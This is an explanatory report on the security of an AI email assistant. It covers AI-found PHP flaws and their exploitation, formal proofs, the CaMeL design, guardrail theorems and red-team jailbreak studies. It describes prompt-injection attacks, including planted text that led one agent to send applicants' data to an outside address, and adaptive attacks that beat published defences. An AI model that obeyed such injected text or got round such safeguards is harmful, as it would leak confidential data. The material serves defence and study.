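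The French security company Quarkslab had already audited PHP on a commission from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency (The PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025). The budget covered only the most critical components, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a good way to fix it. Some of them judged it too complex for an attacker to use, which seemed correct until August 2026.

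On 30 July, Calif, a Californian security company, began examining PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the PHP Foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif identified an exploitable flaw within two weeks. According to OKDIARIO, which cites the companies' own timelines, Calif reported its first flaw on 11 August, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported one on 24 August. OpenAI confirms that Wiz found both flaws independently, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Wiz was looking for something else at the time. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, retelling a report in *TIME*, says that a Wiz researcher had asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in one website program also affected another. After eight hours, the agent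 reported that the attempt had failed but that it had noticed a problem in PHP. The researcher at first took this for a mistake.

The two companies worked separately, but their tools overlapped. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the same model may have led both teams to the same flaws, much as programmers working separately can make the same errors. The double discovery is therefore weaker evidence that the flaws were easy to find by any method, but stronger evidence that an attacker with the same model could find them. Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher, said he had used nothing unavailable to ordinary users. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* also reports his warning that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", so his own skill probably mattered.

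Attackers have used these flaws, so their existence is beyond dispute. Details leaked on 20 October, and the developers released the fix on the 21st, a day early. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon had detected attempts four days before publication. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and eventually millions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that on 23 and 24 October a suspected Chinese state group took control of 25 firewall and management servers made by Palo Alto Networks and gained lasting access to a US government organisation's network. The security company Dream discovered the campaign, and Palo Alto Networks verified it. Dream also found signs that the attackers had used AI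 models themselves.

### How many of the new flaws attackers have used

PHP is a dramatic case, and VulnCheck's figures for January to June 2026 suggest that attackers use few of the flaws found with AI. Its analysts combined a Berkeley research group's list with Garrity's list of flaws credited to Anthropic, which gave 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Across all vulnerabilities in the same period, newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of newly published ones, so flaws found with AI were apparently no more dangerous than others. VulnCheck knew of attackers using one of the flaws that Anthropic had credited to Claude.

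Exploitation also rose only modestly in the wider figures. The number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45% over the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10%, to 495. About 200 vulnerabilities were exploited within a month of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in the corresponding counts for 2025 and 2024. If every additional flaw had immediately carried the usual risk, exploitation should have risen about as fast as publication.

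One measure did get worse, as the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence that attackers were using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Michael Daniel, who leads the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, similarly says in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically used 5 or 6% of vulnerabilities and that nothing suggests a rise, but that working attacks now appear within hours or days instead of months. His percentage is higher than VulnCheck's, probably because it covers a longer period in which attackers could use each flaw.

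These figures have limits that VulnCheck partly acknowledges. Fourteen cases are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication. VulnCheck sells information about exploited vulnerabilities, though that would give it more reason to exaggerate the danger than to play it down. The data end in June, before the attacks on PHP.

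The list's most important limit is that it covers only flaws that somebody found with AI and then published, usually so that others could repair them. It omits flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret. The 1.3% figure therefore measures what happens to flaws after defenders disclose them, not how many flaws attackers have found themselves.

### What a clean record is worth after a jump

Suppose a system has had *y* clean years under a steady amount of attack, and a new method then makes each hour of search *k* times as productive. The old years now count for only *y*/*k* years at the new rate. Putting that into the flat-prior formula gives the chance of five more clean years:

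(*y*/*k*) / (*y*/*k* + 5) = *y* / (*y* + 5*k*)

| Clean years before the jump | No change in search | 10 times better | 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 11 | 69% | 18% | 2% |
| 27 | 84% | 35% | 5% |

If attackers find flaws a hundred times faster, 27 years of survival is about as much evidence of security as three months was before. The evidence weakens on the day attackers get the new method, even though the system and its record haven't changed. Nobody has measured *k* for current AI models. The increase from two working attacks to 181 in the Firefox experiment suggests that a factor of a hundred is possible for some tasks, but that experiment tested how well the models exploit known flaws, not how fast they find new ones.

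The table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every attacker adopts the new method at once and that nobody repairs anything. It may also be too optimistic, because it treats the new method as a faster version of the old one. The attack on SIKE exploited a flaw that older techniques could not have found at any speed. Years of withstanding those techniques are no evidence that a system is free of such flaws.

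The jump in attack methods invalidates a forecast based on a system's security record, but the record remains true. Of the four claims a supplier might make, the claim that OpenBSD contained no such vulnerability was false for 27 years, but the claim that nobody exploited this one was, as far as anyone knows, true throughout. Someone who ran an OpenBSD server from 1998 to 2025 got what they needed from it. A flaw does no harm until someone discovers it, and even then it may be hard to exploit. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes another PHP flaw, dating from 2005, which its researchers also found with AI. They acknowledge that few real websites meet the conditions for attacking it from outside.

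A company that wants no leaks for five years can accept that its systems have flaws, but it has to judge whether methods for finding them will improve. The past offers little help with that. PHP's maintainers were right for two years that nobody could exploit a flaw in PHP, and Wiz's Sagi Tzadik said an attacker couldn't use it, "at least, not a human one". Their assessment depended on who was looking for an exploit, and it had no review date.

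A system's security record is more valuable when it includes exposure to the newest attack method. If a supplier uses the best available model to search the assistant's code for flaws for a month, fixes what it finds, and then finds nothing more in a second month, those two months may be better evidence of security than the preceding decade. They remain good evidence only until attack methods next improve sharply.

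### Whether defenders can get there first

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which is now a routine part of defence. Defenders can search code before releasing it, and a repair protects every user who installs it. They can also use the newest models before the public has access. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview first to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Jake Williams, a security consultant quoted on PHP in The Vanguard USA, thinks the supply of easily found old flaws is limited.

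This works only if defenders find the same flaws that attackers would, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. In the RAND study of secret flaws, outsiders disclosed only 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, the chance that anyone else would report a given flaw within 13 days is about 0.2%. Yet Wiz reported its first PHP flaw 13 days after Calif did. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, however, found that only 85 (0.6%) of the 14,090 findings from its own AI-driven scans also appeared in public sources. Most of those had appeared there two to eight weeks after Unit 42 discovered them.

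Unit 42 infers from the overlap that many organisations are scanning the same software. But the overlap was 85 findings, and nobody else had published the other 14,005. A likely explanation for the difference is that everyone examines the core of PHP, whereas most projects in the scans had under 10,000 lines of code and may attract few searchers. Others may also have found some of the same flaws and not yet published them. If overlap really is low in small projects, their defenders are in the position Anderson described, where they repair many flaws but an attacker needs only one of those that remain. Searching first would then help most with the software that everyone is searching.

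Finding a flaw doesn't make a system more secure until someone repairs it, and repair is much slower. In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were fully patched, partly because Anthropic had people check reports first to avoid overwhelming maintainers. In June, OpenAI said its models were finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers review findings and help write the repairs. Both companies sell the models that create the backlog, but they have no obvious reason to invent it.

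PHP shows why repairs can be slow. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Even with outside help, they needed 71 days from Calif's first report to release a repair, because it required major changes to PHP's engine. Attackers took over the firewalls two or three days later. At the time, 73% of PHP installations ran unsupported versions. Two days after the release, Cloudflare reported that PHP had announced a related flaw in the fully patched versions.

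The attack on the firewalls also used a second flaw, in the Linux kernel, which had been public since May. The US cyber security agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 28 October and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that Palo Alto Networks published its repair for the firewalls on 25 November. That was about six months after the flaw became public, though the company said that customers who had already installed the PHP repair were safe from this route.

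AI models can also turn a published fix into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifiers of known Linux flaws and the code changes that fixed them, and it produced working attacks without further help. One of the harder attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas such work had previously taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. A large effort by defenders to find and fix flaws may therefore leave users who are slow to update worse off for a time, because each published fix makes the flaw easier to exploit on systems that still have it.

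The email assistant has an advantage if its supplier runs it as a maintained service, because the supplier can repair its own servers without waiting for thousands of customers to act. But the supplier still has to work through its own backlog. If its tools confirm 100 flaws a month and its engineers can repair 20, it will have 960 known, unrepaired flaws after a year, and the list of them would be very useful to an attacker. A buyer can ask how long that list is and how old its oldest serious entry is. Those figures are a better guide to the assistant's security over the next five years than the number of flaws the supplier has found.

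## Proofs and designs whose guarantees do not depend on the attacker's skill

The oldest flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD lasted 27 years because nobody had looked closely at the odd message that would trigger it. A mathematical proof about a program covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. If the proof is right, an attacker with better tools can search those inputs faster but won't find one that violates the proven property. A proof's guarantee therefore stays the same when each hour of search becomes *k* times as productive, while a clean record becomes weaker evidence of security.

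Suppose the email assistant passes every message to a small program that compares the recipient's address with a list of employees and blocks the message if there is no match. By following the program's few branches, an engineer can prove that it never sends a message to an address not on the list. The assistant will then be unable to email outsiders for as long as the program runs as written, the list contains only employees, and messages have no other way out. Attackers who cannot defeat the check itself will try to break one of these conditions, so a buyer needs to know how often such conditions fail.

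### What went wrong in verified software

The *kernel* of an operating system controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel do exactly what a formal specification requires. Software checked every step of the proof. No request from a program can therefore make this code crash or write to memory it shouldn't touch. Tests had already found 16 defects, and work on the proof exposed another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, while writing the kernel took about two. Later proofs showed that the kernel keeps one program from reading another's data without permission, and that the compiled machine code matches the C.

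The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, some 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the processor all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler, but not the one about the processor. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory by timing its own operations. No theorem was false, because seL4's code still matched its specification and the confidentiality proof had explicitly excluded timing, but seL4 needed a workaround on those processors.

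Other researchers have searched verified software for faults. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs and compared the results from different compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose middle stages have been proved to preserve a program's meaning. They found wrong translations in its unverified front end and an error in its description of a processor, which omitted the size limit on a number. They found no bugs in the verified middle stages after about six years of processor time, although they found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested.

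*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects each system to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols. One bug resembled prompt injection. The connecting code did not keep data and commands apart, so a client could insert extra commands into a request.

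Cryptographic libraries have had similar trouble more recently. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a library advertised as formally verified, could produce different keys and signatures from the same inputs on different machines. The cause was a faulty substitute for an instruction that some ARM processors lack, in low-level code that had been assumed correct without proof. Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) described more flaws in libcrux and a related library, including a counter that could wrap around and repeat a number that must be used only once. He objected mainly to the advertising, which could lead buyers to think the proofs covered more than they did.

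In these cases the proofs were correct, and the faults were in what they did not cover. The sample is small and includes only programs simple enough for someone to have verified. Still, a buyer who hears that the email assistant contains "verified" software should ask what the proof does not cover, because the bugs are likely to be there.

### Certificates against small changes

Nobody has a formal specification of a good reply to an email, so nobody can prove that a language model always writes one. Researchers have proved narrower claims about learned systems, mostly about image classifiers. An attacker can sometimes alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses *randomised smoothing*, a method that guarantees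 that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer.

The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, asks the classifier to label many such noisy copies, and takes the most common label. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p*_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

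*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

can alter the outcome. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Since *p*_B can be at most 1 − *p*_A, a cautious user can simplify the formula to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). With σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.99, the *certified radius* *R* is about 1.16.

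The guarantee works because two similar images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning label from the rest. If an attacker moves the image a distance *d* straight towards that boundary, the winning label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half until *d* reaches σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). Because this is the worst case, no smaller change to the image can alter the winning label, however skilled the attacker is.

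But the radius is small and hard to increase. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident of a radius of about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius would take more than 500 trillion copies. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it obscures the image. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' method correctly classified 49% of images with a guarantee against changes smaller than 0.5. On the same scale, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.7.

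A guarantee against small changes does little for the email assistant, because an outsider writes the whole email rather than altering an existing one. A small change to a text can also reverse its meaning, as adding "not" does, and then the assistant should respond differently. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to text in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their filter counters an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a harmful request. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on, and checks each shortened version. One of these is the original request, so the filter catches the attack if it would have caught that request alone. This guarantee won't weaken as attackers improve, but it does not cover an attacker who rewords the request.

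### How CaMeL handles a hostile email

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) assumed that a model reading hostile text may obey it. They designed a system called CaMeL to limit the harm this can do, without trying to prove anything about the model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe CaMeL's parts in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to reply to the newest message from a customer, Acme, with the delivery date in Acme's contract.

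1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the message and the contract, extracts the date and sends a reply.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs this program. Only the interpreter can use the tools. It stores the message and the contract without showing them to the privileged model.
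3. When the program needs to extract something from a text, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case a date.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each use of a tool, a *policy* written by the company checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

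If Acme's email contains a hidden instruction to forward a merger file, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can do no more than return a wrong date. The program has no step that opens the merger file, and nothing in the email can add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*. Hostile text may still affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, or corrupt data. If the program took the reply address from the email, for example, the attacker could supply their own. The policy has to handle that case by refusing to send the contract's contents to anyone not on its list of permitted readers.

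If the labels are right and the interpreter works as designed, no email can make the assistant send a confidential document to an outsider, however persuasive the email is and whichever models the supplier uses. The guarantee also depends heavily on the list of tools. In EchoLeak, the data left when Copilot's answer caused a request to an outside server. The same trick could work against CaMeL unless the interpreter treats loading a web address as an action that needs permission.

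### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for assistants that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give an earlier figure of 67% for CaMeL. They also point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a large company would have to maintain many policies.

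Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces task success on newer models. They gave professional tasks to groups of AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and uses tools, and ran CaMeL on each agent separately. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures arose because the privileged model had to settle its plan before seeing any data. For example, the assistant cannot carry out a request to "do whatever the supplier's checklist requires", because text from outside must not decide which actions it takes. More capable models write better plans, but the restriction remains because the protection depends on it.

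These tests ran without company policies, so they probably understate how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking section. Policy checks can stop a job needlessly or too late. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen, so a long job may fail at its last step for lack of an approval. Their extension checks every path through the plan before the plan runs and returns any path that breaks a rule to the planner for repair.

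### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL trusts the employee's request, so it treats any outsider's text pasted into that request as an instruction. Tallam and Miller add that information can escape through side effects such as timing. If a program contacts an outside server once for every item in a confidential list, the server's owner learns the length of the list even though no message contains it.

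Garby and colleagues also found a gap in the labelling. A program can change a variable only if a secret condition is false. When the condition is true, the interpreter skips the line that makes the change, so it never marks the variable as secret. The program can then use the variable to decide whether to send a harmless email, and the recipient learns the secret from whether the email arrives. This contradicts the claim that labels follow every secret. The gap may be hard to exploit, though, because an outsider would need the privileged model to write a program of exactly this form, and that model never receives the outsider's email.

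To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and gave machine-checked proofs of how labelled information can move through any program it runs. Their assistant resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. The two successful attacks need not contradict the theorem, which concerns the flow of labelled information and does not cover everything the benchmark counts as an attack.

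A more serious failure occurs when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send a summary to a coworker. The coordinator did not obey the instruction, but it copied the text into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent trusted requests from the coordinator, so it wrote a plan that also sent the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making the coordinator pass instructions and data separately, with an interpreter to enforce the separation.

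In their larger test, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix. These figures are weak evidence of security against determined attackers, because the attacks were a fixed set and one recent model resisted all of them without any protection. The better reason to trust the fix is the argument that outside text can no longer reach an agent as an instruction. But that argument depends on the labels being complete, and the fix uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same gap that Garby and colleagues found.

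### Taking tools away

A simpler design removes the dangerous tools before the assistant reads anything hostile. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves what this achieves for assistants that fix their plan in advance. Dongol compares the real assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. The real assistant is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn from the imaginary one.

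This standard allows disclosures that the company intends. Suppose the assistant shares an employee's free times with anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by emailing it an order to reveal those times, because an ordinary meeting request would also get them. But an email that makes the assistant add a password reset code to its reply does help the attacker, because no genuine request would produce that code.

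Dongol's main theorem is that the assistant is relatively secure if, as soon as it first reads outside text, it permanently loses every tool an injected instruction could use. This holds for any email and almost any behaviour of the model, assuming each injected instruction triggers a single action. The assistant must lose the tools before or at the moment of reading, because if it reads a hostile email, then a confidential file, and only then loses the ability to send, the attacker can act before that ability is removed.

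An assistant that cannot send after reading cannot answer email, so the company may prefer to have employees approve each reply. Dongol shows that approving the exact text and recipient prevents a planted instruction from using the approval to send something else, whereas approving only the use of the sending tool does not. An attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text, but this reveals far less than leaking the secret itself would.

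The proofs don't cover assistants whose model chooses each step as it goes, so a supplier of such an assistant cannot rely on Dongol's theorem, however carefully it manages permissions. They also don't cover attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, such as deleting files.

### Whether every set of guardrails can be beaten

NIST's June 2026 press release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, announced a proof that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the argument, which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. If the proof is correct, no supplier could truthfully claim that a model with guardrails has no vulnerability.

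Vassilev treats the guardrails as a *checker*, an algorithm that accepts a statement if it comes with a proof the algorithm can verify. He also assumes that prompts can be of any length and that infinitely many of them violate the policy, since an attacker can always pad a harmful prompt with harmless words. His argument then follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He considers the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

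Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A short program could go through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, stop at the first pair the checker accepted, and print that prompt. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to store. For large *n* the program would be shorter than *n* bits, yet it would print a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program that short can print. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

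This conclusion does not follow from the proof. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs that print the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. Vassilev even takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy, by his own definition, blocks. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is also a counterexample, because it is finite and no prompt can defeat it. It would be useless, but a sound impossibility proof has to exclude it, for example by requiring that the guardrail let harmless prompts through.

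The version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length, has further problems. The theorem states that some truth cannot be verified, but one of the proof's two cases relies on the checker failing to verify a false statement. If the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle make a perfect filter. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test them all, but that practical limit does not depend on Gödel.

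Even a correct proof that a successful prompt exists would not show how long attackers need to find it. Vassilev stresses that his argument does not tell them how to do so. He recommends that companies search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, so that finding an attack eventually takes more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible, but the many experiments in which attackers have beaten guardrails support it better than the theorem does. The buyer would also still need to measure how much effort an attack takes.

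### What the model says and what the program lets it do

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a more careful account of which guarantees are possible. They call a filter on a model's output *exact* if it blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. If the model could produce any text, an exact filter exists only when the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on exactly those programs that would do something harmful is not. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for guardrails that decide whether a program may run.

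Suppose an AI writes a program that performs a long calculation and then, if the calculation ever finishes, emails the company's files to a stranger. A filter that correctly judged every such program before it ran could tell whether any calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. But a monitor that watches the program run doesn't need to predict whether the calculation will finish, because it can block the email when the program tries to send it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor stops every forbidden action and no others if the forbidden actions are on a definite list and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one.

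Filters can still be useful despite this result, which does not measure how often they err in ordinary use. A filter that blocks everything it doesn't recognise could be both safe and right almost all the time. A monitor faces the same difficulty as a filter when the forbidden act is to deliver a text with a certain meaning, because it has to judge the text before releasing it.

The rule that the email assistant must never send confidential messages to outsiders involves both kinds of problem. The monitor can check with certainty whether an address is outside the company, but whether a text reveals something confidential depends on its meaning. CaMeL replaces the judgement about meaning with a label that a program can check. As a result, it may block the harmless reply "Thursday suits us" because the assistant consulted a confidential calendar, and it will miss a secret in a file that nobody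 labelled.

For a five-year promise, a supplier would therefore do better to describe what the surrounding program will allow than what the model will write. "The model will not reveal secrets" becomes doubtful whenever attackers learn a new technique or the supplier changes the model. "The assistant sends nothing that came from a confidential file to an outside address, unless an employee has approved the exact message" can survive both. It depends instead on conditions such as these:

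| Condition | How it could fail within five years |
|---|---|
| The monitor sees every way out | An update lets answers load images from the web |
| Confidential files carry the right label | An employee saves a contract in a public folder |
| Requests come only from employees | Someone pastes an outsider's text into a request |
| The monitor and interpreter work as designed | Their unverified code contains a bug |

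If each of these four conditions had a 1% chance of failing in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would hold for five years would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 5% a year, it would be about 36%. These are lower limits on the chance of five years without a breach by these routes, because a failed condition causes a leak only if an attacker notices and uses it.

Attackers' skill matters most for the last condition, because attackers with better tools will find bugs in unverified code sooner. That is a good reason to keep the monitor small enough to verify, as Klein and colleagues did with their kernel. The company can check the other three conditions itself by testing new features before it enables them, auditing its file labels, and looking at what employees paste into their requests.

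## Attack experiments on AI models

Engineers can prove properties of the software around a language model, but they can only learn how the model itself behaves under attack by attacking it. A *red team* is a group that does this with the owner's permission. Red teams often look for a *universal jailbreak*, one reusable method that defeats a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. They have found some in ten minutes, but other tests found none after thousands of hours. The difference is partly due to the models, but much of it depends on who the testers were and what the organisers counted as success.

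### How a red-team evaluation works

The organisers first decide how much access the testers get. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. Testers with *white-box* access can inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. Testers with less access see only its output and the probabilities it gave to alternative words, and those with the least see only the text, as an ordinary customer would. An outsider who writes to the email assistant may not see even the text unless it replies.

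The organisers also choose targets. In a jailbreak test, the targets are requests the model should refuse, such as questions about making chemical weapons. For the email assistant, the organisers could plant a fake contract among the company's files and challenge testers to get its contents out by email.

Researchers need a rule for what counts as a successful attack, because a model under attack may give an answer that sounds helpful but is wrong. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. Graders therefore often compare each answer with a list of details that a useful answer would contain.

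Finally, someone has to record the hours testers spent, including those who found nothing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours on one large test, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Even when a test is carefully run, the total hours may be uncertain by more than a factor of two.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

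The easiest test is to replay attacks that worked on earlier models. Defenders can study the same attacks, so a system may block all of them and still fail against the first new one. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a loop. The attacker, which can be a person or a program, tries a batch of candidate attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, and builds the next batch from the best.

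Researchers learned the value of adaptive attacks from work on image classifiers. Many proposed defences against slightly altered images, known as *adversarial examples*, and others soon broke those defences with variations on known attacks. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fully bypassed six of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted, and partly bypassed a seventh, before the conference met. Nasr and colleagues cite similar failures among defences against data poisoning and several other kinds of attack.

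They argue that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago. A simple program could alter an image to fool a model more reliably than any person could. Automatic searches for hostile text are slow by comparison, and one well-known method makes 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people often find attacks that such programs miss. A developer who tests a defence only with an automatic attack may therefore overestimate its strength.

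In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The new adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Two of the twelve defences try to prevent prompt injection by changing how text reaches the model. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. On AgentDojo, a test set that CaMeL's designers also used, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A contest with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.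 Another defence, RPO, adds an instruction tuned to resist earlier jailbreaks. Two adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time.

A company can't use these percentages to estimate how long its own defences would last. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a product may combine several. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, a full combination protected one model against every participant. But Nasr and colleagues' experiment shows that a defence's score against old attacks can be almost unrelated to its score against new ones. If the supplier of the email assistant advertises that it blocks 99% of known attacks, the company learns very little about how well it would block new attacks.

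### From ten minutes to seven hours

The British government has a red team at the UK AI Security Institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems and found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The report also describes progress. Of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the Institute, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

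A buyer should not assume that trend will continue, because it has only two points and luck affects how long a search takes. If each time came from a single search and search times follow an exponential distribution, the true ratio between the two models' average search times could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. The direction of the trend is believable because the Institute saw developers putting more work into safeguards, but seven hours is still less than one working day for an expert.

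Other figures from the same talk suggest that resistance depends on what a developer chooses to protect. Testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Differences in capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort, not greater intelligence. A company therefore can't assume that its assistant will become more secure whenever the supplier installs a more capable model, or that safeguards built to stop biological weapons will keep its contracts confidential.

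### Thousands of hours against one defence

Anthropic has published unusually detailed records of how much attack effort its safeguards withstood. Its *constitutional classifiers* are models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and stop the conversation when they detect forbidden content. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

In the first public test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the organisers required about the same detail as an unprotected model, nobody got more than six answers.

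One report seemed to succeed. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had detected harmful content. They did not count this against the classifier, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a customer would count it as a failure of the whole system they had bought.

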